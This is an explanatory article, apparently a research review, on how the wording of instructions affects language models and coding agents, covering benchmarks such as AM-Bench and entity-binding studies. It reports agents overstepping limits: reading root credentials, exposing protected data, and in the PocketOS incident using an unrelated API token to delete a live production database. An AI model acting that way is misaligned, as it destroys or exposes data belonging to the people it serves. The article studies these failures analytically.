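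An accurate requirement can also make the result worse, by cueing the model to use a format or method that doesn't suit the task. In the programming study, deleting a line that stated a constraint sometimes turned a wrong program into a correct one. In 39% of those improvements, the line had led the model to read its input in the format of LeetCode, a programming practice site, instead of the task's format. In another 35%, a numerical limit had led the model to use a memorised shortcut that didn't fit. These percentages don't show how often deleting a constraint helps.

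### When instructions conflict

The longer a specification is, the more likely its requirements are to conflict. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the product descriptions had to be easy to skim but could not use Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. A careful writer could meet both requirements with short paragraphs, but the second makes the first harder to meet.

A model that can detect conflicting instructions won't necessarily mention them. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models were good at detecting conflicting constraints when asked to, but sometimes went ahead without comment when simply given the conflicting instructions. Claude models showed more awareness of the conflicts as the number of conflicts rose, but a significant share of their responses still didn't acknowledge them. When a model doesn't mention a conflict, the user has to find out which instruction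 the work breaks.

Conflicts also arise between people who never see each other's instructions. A developer may write a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) requiring output in a format that another program can read, and a user may then ask for something else. In an example from *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the model follows the user, and the program that depends on the output breaks. Huang, Que and colleagues tested nine models on four such conflicts, swapping which instruction appeared in which place. System prompts, project files and user requests tended to prevail over the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable instructions for a type of task). How early or late an instruction appeared in the prompt didn't explain the result. Four conflicts are too few to establish a general ranking, but they suggest that a tool's description is a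 poor place to put an important limit that is stated nowhere else.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several turns of conversation, found that agents had more trouble with an instruction that replaced an earlier one than with an entirely new instruction. The earlier wording probably interferes because it remains in the conversation for the agent to read. Someone who changes a rule in a project file can delete the old version.

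### Instruction files in code repositories

Many programmers put standing instructions for agents in a project file, often called AGENTS.md. Over 60,000 public repositories contain one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted the tasks without an instruction file, with the developers' file, and with a file it had generated itself. On another 300 tasks, from repositories that had no such file, the agents worked either without one or with a generated one. Tests checked whether the code worked.

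The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while the generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and 0.5% on the others. None of these changes was distinguishable from chance. But the agents took more steps, and the generated files raised the average cost by 20% to 23%. The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Descriptions of the repository's layout, which many files contain, didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner.

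These files may help more than the experiment's main result suggests. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in detail, including the expected behaviour, which left less for a project file to add. The tests also checked whether the code worked, but not whether it followed the team's conventions, which are a major reason for writing such a file. Since all the repositories used Python, the models may already have known most of the tools. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as an unusual convention.

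*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result from three Python repositories. General style guides and architecture notes didn't measurably improve correctness, although the study was too small to rule out a gain of around ten points. Supplying the notes selectively did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that one short project-specific command can save more than it costs by preventing failed attempts. It recommends testing each rule's effect on results and cost before making the rule permanent.

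In *MTAC-IFBench*, compliance with rules in repository files declined much less over successive turns than compliance with rules in the user's messages. A rule that must apply throughout a long conversation therefore belongs in a repository file, even if the file makes little difference to whether the code works.

### Specifying first or correcting a draft

Some practitioners favour writing a detailed specification before an agent starts, while others state the intent roughly, let the agent produce a draft and then correct it.

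Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, provide evidence for the first approach. They asked 72 people who had studied requirements engineering to write a small Python program with GPT-4o. One group started immediately. A second had to write down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions beforehand. A third also had to list properties that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. Compared with the first group, the second failed 8.7% fewer hidden tests and the third failed 47.2% fewer.

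The extra headings made people decide things they would otherwise have left to the model. For example, one program had to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", which doesn't specify when the day starts or whether a meeting may run past its end. The comparison somewhat favours the third group, because the researchers designed the hidden tests around categories that closely match its headings, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, filling in a form helped little until it included headings for special cases, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models are weakest on those cases.

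The argument for drafting first is that a draft shows the user the defaults, so they can correct the few that are wrong without having to predict them all. Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt for a single piece of work has succeeded once it yields one satisfactory response. A detailed specification can also be wrong. In an essay for O'Reilly, a technical publisher, a software writer warns that when an agent faithfully carries out a flawed specification, the result looks coherent and may even pass its tests, so the mistake is harder to trace. The writer adds that too much detail can spoil exploratory work, where the user wants to see possibilities they hadn't thought of.

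Users can correct a draft only if they can see what is wrong with it. Onagh and Nayebi asked participants to predict how their programs would perform on hidden tests. Participants who hadn't written out the detailed obligations overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 points, while those who had produced better code and judged it more cautiously. Correcting a draft also requires output that the user can discard, such as a draft email.

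For work that the user can inspect and discard, the choice between writing a specification and correcting drafts depends largely on how often the task will run. Suppose a specification takes 30 minutes to write and saves two five-minute corrections per run. By the third run, it has saved as much time as it took to write. Someone who needs one sales report may as well correct a draft, but someone automating a monthly report should write the specification. They can start by correcting a draft and recording the corrections.

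The O'Reilly essay also favours more detail for routine data processing, where the right answer is easy to define and test, and for chains of agents, where one agent may treat another's misreading as fact. For exploratory work, it recommends stating boundaries and leaving the outcome open. It offers no measurements, but the advice fits the earlier arithmetic, since a misreading does more harm when several agents build on it, and exploratory work has many acceptable outcomes. It also advises deleting design notes once the code makes them redundant, because agents may try to follow both the old notes and the current code.

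### Deciding what to state

A point deserves a place in the specification if it matters and the model doesn't reliably supply it. The threshold rule from the previous section can make this more exact. Let $d$ be the probability that the model gets the point right when nobody mentions it, $s$ the probability when somebody does, and $L$ the loss if it is wrong. Stating the point is worthwhile when

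$$(s - d) \times L > w + h$$

where $w$ is the time it takes to write and $h$ is the expected loss from making the other instructions harder to follow.

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough value for $h$. GPT-4o's average compliance fell from 98.7% with one requirement to 85.0% with 19. If the decline was steady, each additional requirement reduced compliance with each of the others by about 0.76 percentage points. Adding a nineteenth requirement would then cause about 0.14 extra failures among the other 18. At 20 minutes per failure, $h$ is about 2.7 minutes.

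Suppose the model already gets the new point right 98% of the time. Stating it can save at most $0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$ minutes, so the user should leave it out. Newer models probably have a smaller $h$, but even if $h$ were zero, the point would be worth writing only if it took less than 24 seconds. If the model instead gets the point right 30% of the time unprompted and 85% of the time when told, stating it saves 11 minutes on average and is clearly worthwhile. If a mistake would waste 2,000 minutes rather than 20, removing even a 2% risk would save 40 minutes on average, and the user should state the point even though the model usually gets it right.

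To estimate $d$, one can run the task on disposable data without stating the point and compare the results with what one wants. Repeating this after a change of model is worthwhile, since unstated requirements are the most likely to stop being met. Yang and colleagues automated a similar search for Llama 3.3, trying different subsets of the requirements and keeping the one that produced the best answers. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter, and performance improved by 3.8% on average. The search dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, compared with 52.8% of requirements overall.

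Most users won't run experiments for an everyday request, but they can use a list of the details that type of task usually requires. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a method for generating such lists. Prompts that followed them improved performance by 15% to 82% on average. For deleting a release branch, a good list would include whether the team keeps the branches of unsupported versions and whether anyone still needs the unmerged work. It would omit Git's command syntax, which models know well.

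## How missing goals, context and limits cause different failures

Leaving out goals, context or limits causes a different kind of failure in each case, and the kind of failure affects whether anyone notices it. The rule for deciding what to state doesn't distinguish between them, because it treats every point as a probability and a loss.

The most detailed evidence comes from AM-Bench, whose 48 tasks include transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and repairing broken software. Huang and colleagues adapted the tasks from two existing benchmarks. Every task had a full specification and six weakened ones, each of which left the goal, the context or the limits either ambiguous or missing. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 20,160 runs.

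| Specification | Completed the task | Kept the limits | Succeeded (both) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
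| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

For goals, context and limits alike, removing information did more damage than making it vague. Each weakened version lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and their number largely determines what a run costs.

### What a missing goal does

In the line-counting task, the request without a goal gives the file's name and a list of things the agent must not touch, but includes no instruction about what to do. The agent can read the file, but it can't choose a last step because the request doesn't define what would count as finishing. Accordingly, in 80% of the runs with a missing goal, the agent respected the limits but didn't complete the task.

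Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in Codex. This agent tended to pursue the wrong result when the goal was ambiguous and to stop before the required final action when the goal was missing. That action was absent from 71.7% of runs with a missing goal, compared with 26.1% of runs with an ambiguous one. The agent used a tool that served some other plausible goal in 72.8% of runs with an ambiguous goal, compared with 27.2% of runs with a missing one.

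Token use across all the agents fits this pattern. The median run used 58,400 tokens with a missing goal and 91,100 with an ambiguous one, which suggests that many agents without a goal soon ran out of things to try. But among the tenth of runs that used the most tokens in each group, those with a missing goal used more, and 82% of them still didn't complete the task.

A missing goal is easy to detect because the user gets no result or an obviously irrelevant one, and the agent can tell that it hasn't been asked to do anything. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of these runs, far more than in any other version but still a low rate for a request with no goal. GLM-5.3 in Codex left the task unfinished without breaking a limit in 112 of 141 runs, and in 57 of those it never asked a question.

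### Searching for context

An agent with unclear context knows what to produce but not which sources to use. In a task to compile a sales report, the full request limits the agent to the authoritative source. In the ambiguous version, the agent must work out the appropriate context from the available sources, which include neighbouring and archived data, so the natural response is to open several and compare them.

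GLM-5.3 in Codex consulted irrelevant sources of this kind in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and 1.2% of runs with a full specification. Each source it reads lengthens the prompt, which the model processes again on every later turn. Across all agents, runs with ambiguous context took 2.78 more turns and used 69% more tokens than fully specified ones. Huang and colleagues call the search for sources a plausible but unproven explanation for the extra turns and tokens.

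Searching sometimes works when context is ambiguous. GLM-5.3 opened an irrelevant source in 61 such runs and still completed the task in 30 of them. Runs with missing context were cheaper than runs with ambiguous context, but only because agents finished less of the work.

Some of the drop in completion may come from agents not knowing how to format the submission, rather than from failing to find the right data. The full sales request includes a sample submission with the field names and figures filled in, but both weakened versions leave it out. An agent given either weakened version could choose the right source, add up the sales correctly and still hand in a file that the checker rejects.

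### Why agents don't notice a missing limit

When the limits were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full specifications, but every completed run broke a limit. Only 4.7% of the runs without specified limits stayed within them. In one task, GLM-5.3 in Codex had to create a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud. It succeeded in all three runs with the full specification and all three with the limits missing. In the runs with the limits missing, it also read an account profile and the root credentials, which give full control of the account.

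An agent needs a goal and some context to form a plan, whereas a limit only rules plans out. If a specification omits a limit, the permitted plans still work, but some forbidden ones also look acceptable. No tool call fails and no input is missing, so the first sign of a problem may be a password in a tool's output. By then the agent has already opened something it should have left alone.

The agent can't infer much from the silence either. Suppose the specification doesn't mention some point. The user may have forgotten it, or there may have been nothing to say. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the user forgot something is

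$$P(\text{forgotten} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{P(\text{forgotten})}{P(\text{forgotten}) + P(\text{nothing to say})}$$

Almost every request has a goal, so one that doesn't state its goal is almost certainly defective. But many tasks don't need a limit on any given point. To illustrate with invented numbers, if users forget a limit in 5% of tasks, state it in 15% and have none in the other 80%, then when no limit is stated, the user has forgotten one only $0.05 / 0.85 \approx 6\%$ of the time. An agent that asked about every absent limit would ask about 17 questions for each forgotten limit it uncovered. In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in 4.9% of the runs with missing limits, the lowest rate of the six weakened versions.

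Users may not notice afterwards that they left out a limit. In a task to summarise a website's access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports, some from full specifications and others from specifications with ambiguous limits. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had broken a limit in five of the runs. A user could have discovered this only by reading the log of the agent's actions.

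Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the limits first, then the goal, then the inputs. They base this advice on their results but didn't test requests written in that order. The order makes sense for an agent with access to credentials, customer records or a live server, but the goal matters more than the limits for an agent that can only read one public document.

### How far the design supports the numbers

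The 4.7% figure does not estimate how often agents break unstated limits in ordinary work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the tasks tools that could reach protected information or act outside the limits. Leaving a limit unstated often does no harm because the agent never comes near it. Codex also ran with its approval prompts and sandbox turned off, so nobody could refuse an action.

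More seriously, some of the weakened specifications did more than omit a limit. In the published example, a meeting-scheduling task, the full request prohibits opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing limits drops that prohibition and adds a line telling the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which is close to an instruction to do what the full request forbids. The guidelines for constructing the versions permit such lines, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks contain one. A user who merely forgot to include the prohibition would probably see fewer violations than AM-Bench recorded.

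The wording still seems to matter a lot. For GLM-5.3 in Codex, every version of 33 tasks offered both categories of restricted tool. On those tasks, the agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with the full specification, 56 of 99 with ambiguous limits and 98 of 99 with no limits stated. Tool availability can't explain that difference, but the tool descriptions changed along with the requests.

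Agents scored against limits they never saw are likely to have a low success rate, so their score of zero is weak evidence of how carefully they behaved. This version is also useless for comparing models, because all 20 pairings of model and harness scored zero.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so runs that stopped to ask stayed incomplete. LHAW, a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, gives agents a tool for asking the user, but Huang and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on how a particular user replied. To estimate what answers would have been worth, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question:

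$$J' = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. By this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is ambiguous. An ambiguous goal would then lower success more than a missing one, because agents ask about it less than half as often. When limits are missing, success rises only from zero to 3.2%.

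These estimates overstate how much the agents' questions helped. The formula assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't count any violation the agent committed before asking. However, a harness that prompted agents to ask more often could improve results by more than the estimates suggest.

Each run also had a 300-second time limit, which cut off 9.5% of runs with ambiguous context and 3.9% of fully specified ones. Excluding runs that timed out raises success to 30.8% and 79.2% respectively, while success with missing limits stays at zero. The time limit had a larger effect on the comparison between models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out in 17.5% of the weakened runs and the smaller Flash model in 0.3%.

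GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full specifications but the lowest averages across the six weakened versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average across those versions, at 24.8%. How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of weakened runs in NullClaw but 3.0% in OpenClaw, so a user who has seen a model ask about a gap in one product can't assume it will ask about the same gap in another.

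### Succeeding every time

An unclear specification can also make an agent inconsistent, so that it succeeds today and fails tomorrow on the same words. Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ runs of a task. If the agent has run a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

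and the score is the average over all tasks. With three runs per task and $k = 3$, it is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved all three times. An agent with an independent 90% chance on every run has an expected pass^3 of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.90. Their average success is the same, but only the second is predictable enough to leave alone with a task it has already done.

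In AM-Bench, agents with a full specification succeeded at least once on 85.0% of tasks and all three times on 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. Of the tasks they completed at least once, agents completed about 79% all three times when the specification was full, but only about 27% when the goal was ambiguous.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether clearer instructions restore consistency. Computer-use agents operate a desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a program checks each result. GPT-5 read the checking code for 361 tasks and rewrote their instructions, adding only details that the code tested and the original left unclear. Three agents then attempted each task three times with each version of the instructions.

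| Model | Average success, original | Average success, rewritten | All three runs, original | All three runs, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Kimi's gain in tasks solved all three times was small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-5 and Claude, the share of tasks solved all three times rose by more than the average success rate, so the clearer wording made them more consistent as well as more capable.

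Many of the failures came from reasonable interpretations. When asked to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the checker required a new default for all future documents. When asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi attached a comment, but the checker looked for speaker notes. Both agents succeeded on the next attempt, after a simulated user explained the mismatch.

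The gains are probably larger than a user could achieve by writing more clearly, because the rewrites made the instructions fit the checker, which was sometimes wrong. One user asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the faulty checker accepted only three, so the rewritten request asked for three. Another user asked the agent to add a researcher's details to a spreadsheet, and the rewrite included the URL of his profile page, which saved the agent a search that often went wrong. People also corrected by hand 20 rewrites that had made the task impossible and five that had made it trivial.

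Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave agents up to five retries with the original wording. Some agents learned only that they had failed, and others received an explanation of what was wrong. The explanation raised the share of tasks solved in all three trials from 55.7% to 63.2% for GPT-5 and from 49.6% to 63.4% for Kimi, with a smaller gain for Claude. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a rewritten instruction than with retries without an explanation.

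Rewriting the instructions more clearly helps, but GPT-5 still failed at least once in three runs on 42% of the tasks. Removing randomness from a model's word choice isn't a reliable fix either, since it made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so. The published rewrites also mostly add goals and context, such as which setting to change or where to save a file, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a user leaves out a limit on a live system.

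### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a code editor's built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token, a digital key for giving commands to the hosting company Railway, in a file unrelated to its task. With one command, it deleted the volume, which held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms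 had no record of who they were.

Crane wrote his account before he knew whether the data could be saved, and PocketOS at first used a three-month-old copy. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) shows that Crane had already posted the news on 27 April. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent through its API took effect at once. The company has since applied the same delay to the API.

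The incident can be read as a failure caused by a missing limit. The agent had a task in staging, and it may have had no instruction to stay there or to leave other credentials alone. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored an instruction against destructive commands. But the rule he quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", which, taken literally, doesn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. The token worked and Railway required no confirmation, so the agent met as little resistance as the agents in AM-Bench whose limits had been removed.

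The agent may instead have broken a rule it had. Crane says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the agent began its later message by quoting one against guessing, which would cover this case. A competent programmer who had seen only the Git rule would also have understood that it applied even more strongly to a customer database. Crane's post doesn't reproduce the project's rules in full, so readers can't judge how broadly they were written.

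That later message, which the press called a confession, doesn't settle the question. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated every principle it was given. As Live Science points out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The agent was replying to a user who had just lost his database, so an apology was likely whatever had caused the deletion. The message is also weak evidence for a missing limit, because the supposed guess about staging has no other source. The command, the token and the absence of any request to delete something are better supported.

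A missing limit probably explains more of what happened. Of the two rules quoted word for word, the one on destructive commands covers only Git, and the one against guessing doesn't say which actions are off limits. If the limit was missing, a broader rule might have saved the data, but if the agent broke a rule that plainly applied, better wording might not have helped. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the loss in either case. Crane thought he had roughly that kind of token, because he had created it to manage web domains and says Railway never warned him it could do anything else.

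## How an agent ties words to objects

To delete "the old release branch", an agent must issue a command containing one branch's name. Binding is the process of getting from the phrase to that command. The agent finds the referring phrase, gathers the objects it could refer to, chooses one, looks up its identifier and puts the identifier in a tool call. A mistake at any step can produce a valid command that acts on the wrong object, and most systems will run that command without an error message.

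Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, give a formal version. Write $m$ for the phrase and $S$ for the current state of the environment. The candidate set $C(m, S)$ contains the objects that remain plausible once the agent has used everything in the instruction and the records, so an ambiguous phrase leaves more than one. Let $t$ be the tool the agent uses and $\hat{e}$ the object it acts on, and let $t^*$ and $e^*$ be the right ones. A binding failure is then

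$$t = t^* \;\land\; \hat{e} \neq e^*$$

To follow the instruction "Email Alex about the launch", an agent must match both "Alex" and "the launch" to what the user meant. If it sends the right Alex the wrong launch document, it has failed. A test that checks only whether the agent picked the email tool and filled in its fields properly would miss this mistake.

The object that best fits a description can be the wrong one, and a distinction the philosopher Keith Donnellan drew in 1966 helps explain why. A speaker can use a description attributively, to mean whatever fits it, or referentially, to point to something already in mind. "Delete the largest log file" is normally attributive, so the agent can compare the file sizes and delete the largest. "Delete the old release branch" is usually referential. The user has a particular branch in mind and may be mistaken about its age. If so, even a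 careful search for the oldest branch will find the wrong one.

### Candidates the agent never sees

Some earlier systems gave the model a list of candidates to choose from. In *ReALM* (2024), another part of the system supplied a list of entities, and the model picked the one that "her" meant in "Text her". An agent with tools has to collect the candidates itself, usually by searching, and it can't choose an object that the search didn't return.

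Many searches return only some of the matches. In WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks, several search tools return at most five results, and the limit appears in their descriptions. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, found that models still sometimes treated the first five calendar events as the complete set and stopped looking. The harness can remove more. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes one that truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results because they were too long. Within the truncated results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls and another in 99.3%. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) notes that an agent generally told the user when a tool refused access, but often didn't mention that a tool's results might be incomplete.

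Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured how much the form of a search result affects whether an agent goes ahead with a request. In one of their 16 tasks, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which implies that only one reservation fits. Cancelling is irreversible, so an agent that finds two should ask which one the user means. The researchers kept the request the same, varied what the search returned, and counted how often agents went ahead. They tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra).

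| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record, from a tool whose description states that limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
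| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier models reported the count correctly when asked separately, so many of them acted despite being able to read it. One search call would have found the second reservation. The models rarely cancelled in runs where they opened it, but they cancelled in about three quarters of the other runs. The newest models opened it every time. More reasoning had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort, which cut its mistaken actions to under 5%.

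Extra care can't help if the search hides the second record completely. Let $P_1$ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and $P_2$ the same probability when two do. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$|P_1 - P_2| \le d$$

where $d$ is the total-variation distance between what the agent observes in the two situations. It is 0 if the observations follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When $d$ is 0, an agent can avoid acting on the wrong record only by also acting less often when there is just one. Zhao and colleagues tried a line in the prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorised. It cut action on a single record by more than 20 percentage points for most agents. But when the search showed only the first match, each agent's rate with two records stayed within nine points of its rate with one.

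The remedy in such cases is a better search tool. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched, task completion stayed close to its level without the second customer. This works for customers who know their street and answer truthfully.

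### Choosing between candidates

When a word could refer to either of two objects, the agent needs information that distinguishes them. If the company has two people called Alex, a recent email thread might show which one the user means. Users can also add details to the request, but Zhao and colleagues found that some details help and others do harm.

In one task, the user asks the agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account, but her record shows that she is still assigned to a project. In tasks like this, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs. When the user added that she wasn't assigned to any project, which the record contradicted, the rate fell to 28%. The agents mostly treated the statement as something to check. Adding "There is only one" to requests like the one about Sophia Silva instead raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 agents, even though the search had counted two. A checkable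 detail about the object can therefore be worth including even if the user might be wrong about it, because a mismatch gives the agent a reason to stop. A general assurance that nothing else matches is much less useful.

Dates cause a different difficulty, because "latest" can refer to more than one kind of date. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, distinguish the time when something happened from the time when a system learned of it. A photograph taken in 2023 and imported in 2024 may be the latest by import date but not by the date it was taken. Similarly, if someone buys a ticket on 26 January for travel on 28 January, an agent looking for "my latest trip" could go by either date.

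The file that "the latest report" refers to can also change while the agent works. A colleague might upload a new report after the agent has searched but before it sends the email. For a one-off request, the agent can keep its target fixed by finding the file's identifier once and using it throughout. If the instruction is to send the latest report every Friday, the agent has to repeat the search each week, or it will keep sending the first week's file.

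An agent can also link a word to an object before it has enough evidence. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a user's family messages and bank transfers mention "mom", which sometimes means the user's mother and sometimes their mother-in-law. If the software links "mom" to one of them at the first mention, later evidence can't easily correct the link, because a wrong link looks the same as a right one once it is stored. Cheng and colleagues propose keeping both candidates until a second source, such as a document stating the relationship, shows which woman is meant. A transfer marked "mom living expenses" isn't enough, since either woman might receive one. Cheng and colleagues have built the retrieval part of their system but not the part that would keep both candidates, so the idea remains untested.

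Something similar can happen within a single run when an agent settles on one interpretation early and so fails to revise it when it should. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls this "premature commitment". The agent's later steps may be consistent with each other but still rest on a wrong first reading. For example, if the user meant version 1 by "the old release" but the agent decides early on that it means version 2, the agent may spend the rest of the run confirming that version 2's branch is safe to delete.

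### From the choice to an identifier

The agent still has to turn its choice into an identifier that the tool accepts, and it can fail by inventing one. In 2024, GPT-4 sometimes sent emails to wrong addresses because it imitated the sample address, name@example.com, in a tool's description. Styles and Miller found that current models almost always look up the real address, although GPT-5.5 once wrote to an "@example" address.

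A project or customer may also appear in several systems under different identifiers. According to Ahmed's *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a query that uses the wrong kind can be valid but return an empty or incorrect result. Suppose an agent searches for Acme Corp by its billing number in an orders database that uses customer numbers. The search finds nothing, and the agent reports that Acme has no open orders. Ahmed recommends a registry that maps each customer to its identifier in every system, so the model doesn't have to work out the translation from a prompt.

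Ahmed also compared an agent that queried the data directly with one that first checked permissions, identified which customer the question meant, and stopped if it lacked information. On 21 synthetic questions, the staged agent reached the right outcome 95% of the time, compared with 43% for the direct agent. The direct agent gave eight confidently wrong answers, while the staged agent gave none. But on the questions both answered, both were 90% accurate. The staged agent did better because it refused forbidden requests and stopped at doubtful ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about binding.

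### The right tool on the wrong object

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tried to measure binding on its own. They wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking, and gave them to five models (two Amazon Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model attempted each task with six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. No run used the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required the agent to act, 24.0% to 26.0% of runs used the right tool on the wrong object. The table gives the rates for the simplest method, in which the model went straight from the request to a tool call.

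| Condition | What makes the reference hard to bind | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Only one candidate fits | 0% |
| Name collision | People or objects share a name | 20% |
| Document version | There are several versions or similar titles | 0% |
| Temporal | The answer depends on a date or on which instance of an event is meant | 100% |
| Account collision | Several customer or subsidiary records fit | 0% |
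| Near duplicate | Titles and other details almost match | 0% |
| Cross-system | The same name appears in several systems | 20% |
| True ambiguity | Nothing in the request or records settles it | 100% |

The published percentages imply that 13 of the 60 tasks, eight temporal and five truly ambiguous, produced 65 of this method's 78 errors. The agents had little chance on the truly ambiguous tasks, because the method required them to act and the scoring counted any action as wrong. On the temporal tasks, models typically rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch event. All five models failed all eight temporal tasks, which may reflect something those tasks had in common as much as a general weakness with dates. Giving the agent a retrieved list of candidates left the error rate at 26.0%, because the list doesn't show which candidate the user meant.

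The other two methods put a gate before the tool call. The agent could act only if one candidate was well supported and clearly ahead of the next. Otherwise, it had to stop or ask. The stricter version also required the agent to record its evidence for the choice. Both eliminated actions on the wrong object, but the share of tasks the agent completed correctly fell from 74.0% to 31.7% with the simpler gate and 26.0% with the stricter one. Only the five truly ambiguous tasks, 8.3% of the total, needed an answer from the user, yet the agent stopped or asked in 68.3% of runs with the simpler gate and 74.0% with the stricter one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but their measure covers only the unambiguous tasks, so it doesn't count questions about references that the agent could have resolved.

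Whether such a gate is worthwhile depends on the action. Per 100 runs, the simpler gate avoided 26 wrong actions and caused about 68 interruptions. If each interruption takes five minutes and leads to the right action, the gate saves time when a wrong action wastes more than about 13 minutes. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate the risk of acting on the wrong object as low for reading, medium for drafting, high for sending, sharing or updating, and critical for deleting, cancelling or closing. Opening the wrong document would usually waste less than 13 minutes, but deleting it could waste far more.

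### What happens when the wording gets vaguer

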